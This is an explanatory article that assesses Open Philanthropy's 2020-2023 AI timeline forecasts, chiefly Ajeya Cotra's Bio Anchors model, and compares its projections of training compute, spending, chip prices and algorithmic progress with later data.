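# How Open Philanthropy's 2020 to 2023 AI forecasts have fared

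## What Open Philanthropy's researchers forecast, and how the main model works

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. How much it should spend on that work, and whom it should fund, depends partly on how soon such AI arrives. Between 2020 and 2023 its researchers wrote a series of long reports estimating when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition concerns only effects, so one program or thousands could meet it. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the organisation, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk that TAI would make the economy double about every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now.

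The best known of the reports, Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, as one half of a forecast of when somebody could afford to do so. The draft and its model are both usually called Bio Anchors. Its median date for TAI was about 2050. In 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten praised much of the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but wrote that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". A forecast like this can be wrong in its structure or in any of its inputs, and errors in two inputs can cancel each other out, so it helps to know how the model works before judging its results.

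### The reports, 2020 to 2023

Joseph Carlsmith supplied the biological starting point. His 2020 report on how much computing power would match the human brain arrived at a central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and 1e15 is shorthand for a 1 with fifteen zeros after it. Some of the numbers below have more than forty.)

Cotra built on that estimate. She worked on the draft from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it that September, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022). She started three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and stopped a month after it released GPT-3, which matters for judging what she could have known.

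In March 2021 Tom Davidson published a report on what he called semi-informative priors. It leaves out nearly all the detail of how AI works and starts from general considerations, such as how long people have been trying to build AI and how long other ambitious research goals took. The same year, Carlsmith published another report, on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Its argument includes the probability that capable, agentic systems (AI that can make plans and act on them) become feasible by 2070. This is a different event from the one Cotra forecast, because such systems could be feasible before they have changed economic growth rates.

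Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote up the research for general readers. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he called Bio Anchors the best available method for such forecasts, but he trusted it less than a climate model, which has decades of expert work behind it. He focused on AI that could automate all the human activities that speed up science and technology, a slightly narrower category than TAI. He wrote that his best guesses about dates were similar to those of Bio Anchors.

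Davidson's takeoff model came last, in January 2023. It estimates both when advanced AI would arrive and how long it would take to get from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, measured by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

This table gives the dated probabilities of TAI. The figure in the top row predates the reports and comes from a 2016 blog post by Karnofsky. Cotra told Filan that testing it was, loosely, one aim of her work, because a chance of that size within 10 to 20 years would change which grants made sense.

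| Forecast | Near term | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's blog post of 2016, as cited to Filan | at least 10% by 2036 | none given | none given |
| Bio Anchors (2020), in the later words of Cotra | about 15% by 2036 | about 2050 | none given |
| Bio Anchors, as reported in 2021 by Karnofsky | over 10% by 2036 | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Bio Anchors, as read in 2022 by Epoch AI | about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031 | 2052 (about 47% by 2050) | about 78% |

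Three of the rows describe the same model but give slightly different dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains part of the difference by noting that the curve crosses 50% in 2052 and that Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, gives the same 2031 and 2052. Karnofsky gives 2055. For scoring, the headline forecast is no more precise than "somewhere from 2050 to 2055".

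### From a human brain to a training requirement

From the 1990s on, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power, projected the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI roughly when hardware that matched the brain fell to, say, $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts used the wrong cost, because owning a computer that could run a human brain does not give anyone the program, and finding the program costs far more than running it once. In machine learning, training is the search for the program, so Bio Anchors estimates the cost of training.

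To make this tractable, she asked in what year a single project could afford the computation to train one model that would have a transformative effect if copies of it were at work everywhere. She used that year as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. The estimate could be too late if several specialised models together have that effect before any one model could, or too early because a developer with enough computing power may still lack the data or the training environments.

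The calculation combines the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, with a projection of how many FLOP developers can afford. Estimating the requirement takes most of the work and accounts for most of the uncertainty. Cotra gave it a probability distribution that spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The main line of reasoning starts from Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP per second, which rests on a simple picture of the brain in which each synapse fires about once a second and each firing counts for one to ten operations. Cotra multiplied this by ten. A transformative model might need somewhat less than a whole human mind, which would lower the requirement by perhaps one order of magnitude, but engineered things tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their evolved counterparts, as cameras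 are compared with eyes. The result is a model that performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person would in one second. For text, that is three or four words.

Next comes the size of the model. Cotra assumed that it would look like the neural networks of 2020, in which each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) does a fairly fixed amount of work every time the network runs. That gave her a central guess of 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training data, and she estimated how much more from experiments on existing ones. Put together:

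Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The part in brackets is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs during training. Cotra's central values were about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time the model must run to get one useful piece of feedback. H is about a second or less for a network learning to predict the next word, but it might be a year for one learning to run a company, because it could take that long to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

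Cotra worked through a small example, estimating the cost of training a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Learning a game takes a person hours, so she set H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a network larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The product is about 2e25 FLOP. (The printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but only 3e9 gives the stated total.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that comes to $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games.

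The transformative case uses the same formula with much larger numbers. With 3e14 parameters, the bracketed term comes to roughly 6.5e14 pieces of feedback. If each takes a subjective year, the total is about 2e38 FLOP. If each takes half a minute, the total is a million times smaller. Cotra used a distribution for every input instead of a single value, so her medians differ from these simple products, in the short-horizon case by more than a factor of ten. But the example still shows how heavily the total depends on the time each piece of feedback takes.

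### The argument over horizon length

Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. Anything from one subjective second to several subjective years seemed plausible to her.

Cotra based her case for long horizons on how quickly a model would need to learn. To speed up economic growth tenfold, a model trained in 2020 would have had to learn new jobs or new fields of research about as fast as people do. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network slightly after each batch of examples, so learning is slow. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of some 3,000 years of reading. DeepMind's AlphaStar had played 400,000 subjective years of the game StarCraft, which a professional learns in a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers would write a much better learning rule by hand. They might instead use the slow method to search for a network that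 itself learns quickly, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution appears to have done something like this with animals, and each comparison between learners took about a generation. By analogy, meta-learning would need months or years for each piece of feedback.

But she also listed many ways around the problem. People who know which actions tend to work out later can judge a model's behaviour immediately, as adults do with children who don't want to brush their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain the steps into a long argument, and then train the model to reach the conclusion directly. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. For example, OpenAI's system for the game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about twenty.

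The effective horizon depends heavily on how far these tricks go, as Cotra showed with a toy calculation. It assumes that some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is then 4.4 subjective years if the fraction is 0.2, and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. Nobody in 2020 knew the fraction. Cotra leaned towards long horizons at first but ended up very unsure. She observed that different hunches on this point seemed to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

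In the same pages, Cotra wrote that she expected the techniques for shortening horizons to require years of accumulated know-how, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She added that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Bio Anchors keeps the weights on each horizon fixed, which she knew at the time would make its dates later.

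### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra set out six hypotheses about the training requirement, each with its own distribution, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. Each hypothesis is called an "anchor" because it ties the unknown requirement to a quantity based on biology.

| Anchor | What fixes the requirement | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation one brain does from birth to age 32, plus a large allowance | 1e28 | 5% |
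| Short-horizon neural network | a brain-scale network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | a brain-scale network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | a brain-scale network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
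| Evolution | the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of the six | more than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Some summaries carry slightly different weights and medians; these are the ones in the part of the draft that sets them out.

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second does 1e24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied that by a thousand, mostly because existing models already needed vastly more data than a child sees. She still didn't believe the result. AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and if spending a few thousand times as much were enough to build a machine that could transform the economy, some rich company should have done it already. She turned this "efficient markets" argument into a correction for all six distributions.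 It rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and very little from the others. It also moved the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28.

At the other end, the evolution anchor multiplies 1e16 seconds of animal history by 1e25 FLOP per second across all the creatures alive at once, most of them tiny and worm-like. Cotra regarded it as close to an upper limit. By this count, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet it learned to play StarCraft. She still left the median at 1e41 FLOP, partly to make up for things she had not counted.

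The genome anchor is based on the idea that researchers might find something as compact as the genome. Natural selection searched over genomes of about 750 megabytes, which then built large brains. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor too, because if it were that easy, the system that learns video games quickly would have cost under $3 million, and someone would already have demonstrated it.

The three neural network anchors share the remaining 65% of the weight. Cotra described the long-horizon version as a "naive default" that erred on the conservative side, and thought it about 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. She considered the medium horizon most likely. If the weights are added in order, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, they reach half the total around the middle of the medium-horizon distribution, so the headline date depends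 heavily on when developers can afford about 3e34 FLOP. At 2020 prices, that would have cost $300,000 trillion, far more than the world's total wealth.

The last 10% covers the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. In her timeline calculation, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case, so the model's probability of TAI by 2100 cannot exceed 90%, whatever happens to chips or budgets.

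### When the requirement becomes affordable

Three trends close the gap between the requirement and the budget.

Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement because better methods need less computation to reach the same result. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain that depends on the anchor. Epoch AI notes that she relied mainly on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency after 2012. A gain of that size over six or seven years implies a halving time of little more than a year. She assumed much slower progress for transformative AI.

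The second trend is the falling price of computation. The model assumes that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a figure Cotra called optimistic, and that this amount doubles about every 2.5 years, reaching 4e17 by 2025. She expected the improvement to level off after about six orders of magnitude.

The third is willingness to spend. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, when the largest training run would cost $1 billion in computation. She then expected it to double about every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy. She set that ceiling with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project in mind.

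Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress into a single quantity, the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e26 FLOP in 2025, and methods have improved since 2020 so that the same result takes a quarter of the computation. The run has an effective compute of 4e26 FLOP in 2020 terms, because a developer in 2020 would have needed four times as much computation to get the same result. The crossing date is the same whether one treats algorithmic progress as lowering the requirement or as raising effective compute.

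A rough version of the forecast uses an algorithmic halving time of 2.5 years. In 2025, the largest training run costs $1 billion and uses 4e26 FLOP. Over the ten years to 2035, spending doubles five times and FLOP per dollar doubles four times, so the largest run grows 512-fold, to about 2e29 FLOP. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required six times between 2020 and 2035, a factor of 64. Effective compute in 2035 is therefore about 1.3e31 FLOP, just above the short-horizon median of 1e31.

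By 2045, spending has reached its ceiling, which is $400 billion if the largest economy produces $40 trillion a year. A dollar buys about 1e20 FLOP, and algorithms have improved by another factor of 16. Effective compute is about 4e34, which passes the medium-horizon median of 3e34. The long-horizon median is still more than 1,000 times higher, and spending can now grow only as fast as the economy, so reaching that median takes well over another decade.

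This sketch uses medians, whereas Cotra's model carries the full distributions and the separate limits on algorithmic gains through to 2100. For each year, her model calculates how much of the weighted probability falls at or below the amount of compute developers can afford. The sketch still gives a result close to her headline forecast, and it shows how much the early dates depend on a few numbers. If spending grew faster, algorithms improved faster, or the first billion-dollar training run came sooner, the crossing points for the anchors that require less compute would come years earlier. Changing the horizon weights would shift those points by decades.

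Bio Anchors also covers AI well short of transformative. On its scale of brain sizes, the models of 2020 were somewhat above bees and below mice. Karnofsky inferred that models would be near human size after growing another hundredfold to thousandfold, and that developers might then train them to do anything a person can do with about one second of thought. Cotra thought that networks trained on short-horizon tasks, with methods close to those of the time, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. Her examples included customer service calls, routine programming and a research assistant's errands.

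### What the authors disclaimed

At the start of every part of the draft, Cotra warned that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share its key graphs on social media. She was blunter about the inputs in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post that announced the draft. She wrote that she had concentrated on the structure, that the particular estimates were "very much in flux", that there might well be errors, and that she had received comments since July that she had not yet incorporated. People soon shared the graphs on social media anyway, and the draft became the standard reference on the subject with its provisional numbers still in it.

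The model also deliberately leaves some things out. It treats computation as the bottleneck, though Karnofsky pointed out that a project also needs researchers, experiments, and above all a way to give the AI model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. It also excludes outside events that could slow or stop development, which Epoch AI lists among its limitations. Cotra allowed for some of this when she interpreted the output. She thought it gave too much probability to the next few years, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too little to the distant future, because researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods by then. She considered it most useful for the period in between. Karnofsky felt that the model was more likely to forecast TAI too late than too early, and he singled out the horizon lengths as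 a place where it was "definitely erring in a conservative direction".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, attacked the method in 2021. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that much of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the draft does not make. He distinguished the model's estimate of when enough computation becomes affordable from a forecast of TAI that takes everything into account. The distinction is fair, but Cotra later wrote that in 2020 the model's results had been close to her overall probabilities, because no other approach to the question had moved her far from them.

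## Records of spending, chips and training runs

For 2025, Bio Anchors projected a largest training run of 4e26 FLOP, based on $1 billion of spending at 4e17 FLOP per dollar. The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts that run at about 5e26 FLOP. GPT-3, the largest language model when Cotra finished her draft, had taken less than a thousandth as much, so a projection that came within 25% looks very good. But the projections for spending and FLOP per dollar were each off by a factor of about two, in opposite directions.

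### Three ways to price a training run

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate how many chips it used and for how long, and then put a price on them. These estimates diverge on the price. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) examined 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, and that training the model cost $40 million.

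The first figure is the purchase price of the whole cluster, including servers and networking. The cluster can later train or serve other models, so attributing the full price to one model overstates that model's cost. The second figure is the amortised cost, which counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of hardware and starts a three-month run on it a year later. The hardware is worth $72 million when the run starts and loses about $6 million of value during it.

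The third method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. The resulting costs were about twice the amortised ones on average, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. Rental rates tend to overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or have a private deal with a cloud provider.

All three measures grew at nearly the same pace. Amortised cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the other two rose 2.5-fold. The choice of method therefore hardly affects the trend, but it can change the cost of a single model by a factor of twenty, which matters because Cotra's $1 billion figure is for a single model. She derived her FLOP per dollar from the hourly rent of a chip, so the cloud price is the closest match to her figure, followed by the amortised cost. The price of the cluster is not a comparable measure.

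None of the three covers the whole cost of developing a model. When Cottier and colleagues added experiments and failed attempts, GPT-4's amortised hardware cost rose to $90 million. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined this way, research staff's pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development costs. The $1 billion in Bio Anchors also excludes these costs, because it covers only the computation in one final run.

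### A billion dollars in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known run, cost $490 million. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours of use of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gives the same total. Cotra's central forecast was therefore about double the estimated cost, and her more conservative figure of $300 million was too low.

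Her forecasts of spending in earlier years were also a little high. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $80 million at rental prices, so spending was up to a year behind her forecast. The lag was similar in 2025. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026.

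That is still sooner than the trend published by Cottier and colleagues in 2024 implied. They extrapolated from GPT-4 and expected the first publicly announced billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Their growth rate gives about $310 million for July 2025, well below the estimate for Grok 4. They also cited a much bolder claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

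Published estimates do not support Amodei's claim. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released that May, used 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total, but labels the figure speculative. However, Cotra was forecasting the largest run that anyone completed, published or not. She guessed in 2020 that the largest proprietary runs were already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's. A billion-dollar run that a company completed in 2025 but did not disclose would count in her favour, so the public record gives only a lower bound on the size of the largest run.

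Some companies had enough money for a $1 billion training run. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies a 2025 budget of around $17 billion, about half of which went to research and training. A $1 billion run would have taken perhaps an eighth of the research and training money.

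Companies spent the money differently from how Bio Anchors assumes. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares. At all three, most of the compute spent on research and development went to work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Cotra's spending forecast was higher than the cost of the largest known training run, but far lower than a leading developer's total spending on research computing.

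### What a dollar buys

In 2022 Cotra concluded that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as the 1e17 FLOP she had used as her starting value. She gave three reasons. Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which was already being replaced in 2020, and its successor, the A100, offered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. She had used the public rental price, but big companies pay roughly 2.5 times less. She had also assumed that chips in a training run deliver a third of their rated speed, when developers were by then getting about half, a further factor of 1.5. The three factors multiply to 9.4.

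She treated this as a one-time adjustment and kept the rate of improvement at a doubling every 2.5 years. Later data support that rate. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI hardware per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year (90% interval 1.25 to 1.47), which means it doubles every 2.3 years (1.8 to 3.1).

The doubling time depends on the kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers but every 1.8 years for one type of 16-bit operation. Chips do more operations per second when the numbers are less precise, and AI developers have moved towards less precise numbers over time, which gives them occasional gains on top of the yearly trend. A single doubling time can't capture both the trend and these gains, but Cotra's value is well within the range.

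The corrected starting value gives a less accurate projection of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. Dividing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP by $490 million gives about 1e18, which is two and a half times the original projection but only about a quarter of the corrected one. An H100 has a rated speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at $2 an hour a dollar buys at most 1.8e18 FLOP, less than half the corrected projection. A run in 8-bit arithmetic could have come closer, because the chip's rated speed doubles.

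GPT-4 gives a similar result. Its training took roughly 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, in the range that Epoch AI gives for models of its scale. At a cost of about $80 million, that is between 1e17 and 5e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's original path gives 1.7e17 for 2022, which is nearer than the 1.6e18 on her corrected path. She was right that she had started too low, but she seems to have overcorrected. This may be partly because ChatGPT came out a few months after she made the correction and set off a rush for Nvidia's chips, and buyers in a shortage can't expect the discounts she had in mind.

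### How the 2025 projection came out right

The table shows how the errors combine.

| For 2025 | Bio Anchors (2020) | With the 2022 price correction | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $1 billion | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | 3.8e18 | about 1e18 |
| Training compute | 4e26 FLOP | 3.8e27 FLOP | about 5e26 FLOP |

The spending forecast was 2.0 times too high and the price forecast was 2.5 times too low, so the total was 1.25 times too low. If Cotra had corrected only the price forecast in 2020, she would have projected more than seven times the compute that xAI used.

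Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements by xAI, "which are often vague", and on an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3. If xAI used twice as many chip-hours as Epoch estimated, the run cost about $1 billion and took 1e27 FLOP. Cotra's spending forecast would then be right, and her forecast of total compute would be 2.5 times too low. FLOP per dollar wouldn't change, because the extra hours raise cost and compute by the same factor.

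The least certain part of the price comparison is how fast the chips ran. The published totals imply that each H100 averaged 5.6e14 FLOP per second, which is 57% of its rated 16-bit speed and above the 50% that Cotra assumed in 2022. At a third of the rated speed, the same chip-hours would have produced 3e26 FLOP, or 6e17 per dollar. Her original forecast of FLOP per dollar would still be too low, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.5. It is therefore fairly safe to say that she underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. The conclusion that she overestimated spending depends on one rough count of chip-hours and on the assumption that nobody has hidden a larger run.

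None of these errors changes the forecast date of transformative AI much. When training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of two shifts the date by about five months. A wrong growth rate shifts it much more when compounded over several decades.

### Growth, and longer training runs

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Cotra also expected fast growth up to 2025, with the largest training run increasing 200-fold, from 2e24 FLOP at the end of 2020 to 4e26 in 2025. After that, she expected it to grow only 1.9-fold a year, reaching about 9e27 FLOP by 2030. Fivefold annual growth from the same 2025 level would reach more than 1e30.

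*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and price, but this holds better for 2025 than for her assumptions about later years. Her price trend could remain accurate. Her spending trend of 1.4-fold a year is much slower than the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues measured, and the difference compounds to a factor of about 14 over five years.

Spending and hardware prices don't quite account for the measured growth in compute. Cost grew 2.4-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.35-fold, which together give 3.2-fold growth in compute, short of the observed four- to sixfold. Training in lower-precision number formats probably explains some of the gap, since Cottier and colleagues took their hardware trend from 32-bit performance. Developers also run their chips closer to rated speed than they used to. Epoch AI found that the share of rated speed achieved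 rose about 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models had usable figures. The studies also cover different years and sets of models.

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer, which doesn't require a larger cluster. Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

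Bio Anchors has no term for the length of a training run, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts as one of its omissions. But Cotra measures spending in rental costs, and renting a cluster for twice as long costs twice as much. Her spending forecast therefore already covers longer runs, and multiplying growth in rental cost by growth in run length would count the extra months twice. The omission would be an error if spending meant the price of the cluster, because a run twice as long would then yield twice the compute for the same money.

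Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because waiting has a value of its own. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it starts L years ahead, it gets L years of computation, but it commits itself to the chips and methods of the starting date. Those are worse than the ones available at the end by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the rate at which chips and methods improve together. The useful computation is proportional to

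L × e^(−gL)

and this is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, about fourfold in all. That makes g equal to 1.4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, training runs reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation is simple and leaves out, for example, developers' ability to add new chips partway through a run and the disadvantages of a late release. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else compensated, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, still nearly twice the rate in Bio Anchors. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

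### Money, power and chips in 2026

The largest cloud and internet companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Bio Anchors limits spending on a single training run to 1% of the largest economy's output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts that ceiling at $233 billion in 2021. A handful of companies were investing about three times that amount in one year, about two decades before the model's projected date for spending to reach the ceiling.

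The two figures measure different things. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, and Axios notes that some of the $700 billion goes on maintaining existing infrastructure and on leases and power contracts for future capacity. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. But these developers' budgets have grown even faster than the cost of training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million.

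Bio Anchors models the supply of computation as a smooth price trend and sets no separate limits on finance, electricity or chips. All three were under strain by 2026. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so faster growth would mean more borrowing or outside investment. It also estimated the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

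The power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, so companies have found ways to supply the power so far. According to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip output in 2025 more than the processors themselves. By May 2026 memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

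These limits slow growth from a level already well ahead of Bio Anchors. In September 2026, the largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and drew about 1.1 gigawatts. Using all of it for a single 100-day run, at the speed per chip implied for Grok 4, would provide about 3.4e27 FLOP. At $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, the rent would cost about $3.4 billion. Bio Anchors doesn't forecast a run of that size until 2028.

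### Missing runs and blurred boundaries

It is unknown whether anyone carried out such a run in 2026. Grok 4, by then more than a year old, was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's data that September. Bio Anchors projects about 7.5e26 FLOP for 2026, while continuing the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5e27. This is the first year in which Cotra's projection and the historical trend clearly differ. Telling which is closer would require training compute estimates for the closed frontier models released that year, and no well-grounded ones are public.

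Even if developers disclosed everything, it would be harder now than in 2020 to say how large a training run is. GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text, in one long run whose FLOP are easy to count. Developers now follow that stage, called pretraining, with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, the same work a model does when it answers a user.

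When Epoch AI estimated the long-run trend in training compute, it left out two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because most of their training compute went to simulating games to generate data. Including just those two would have distorted the whole trend. Language models now also generate much of their own training material, and an estimate of the trend can no longer leave them out.

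Models are also trained on the output of other models, which makes it unclear which models' computation to count. Amodei evidently saw this problem, because Epoch AI quotes him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Without the second statement, the cost would be a poor measure of the computation behind the model.

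The size of the largest run has also become a poorer guide to which model is best. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect it lacked improvements in method that xAI's competitors had made. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a large run.

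## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Bio Anchors represents improvements in training methods with a single number, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to halve. Cotra put this at two to three years, while most later estimates are under a year. That difference explains nearly all of the gap between the effective compute she projected for 2025 and what developers probably had.

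### A number taken from image recognition

Cotra relied mainly on one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which measured how much computation newer methods need to match an old result. The old result came from AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks on the same photographs until each did at least as well, and counted the FLOP this took.

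GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, and two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less. The 2019 record holder, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less because it made about 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half the computation. Including AlexNet, the six models span seven years and fit a steady trend in which the computation halves about every 16 months.

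The 44-fold figure is less solid than the smooth trend makes it look. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training, and this change alone often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

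Cotra then used her judgement to lower the rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints her reasoning. She thought progress on ImageNet would probably overstate progress towards a transformative model, because ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not tune their methods to train one with less compute. Any savings would have to carry over from other tasks, and might have to come from several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and the control of movement.

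Cotra also had a figure from Hernandez and Brown, who report that commercial software for a class of optimisation problems halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years. She had a second-hand summary of Grace's 2013 review of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, but she didn't examine the review closely because most of it predates modern neural networks. She considered the steady rate of progress separately from the chance that a breakthrough would make an impossibly expensive model affordable.

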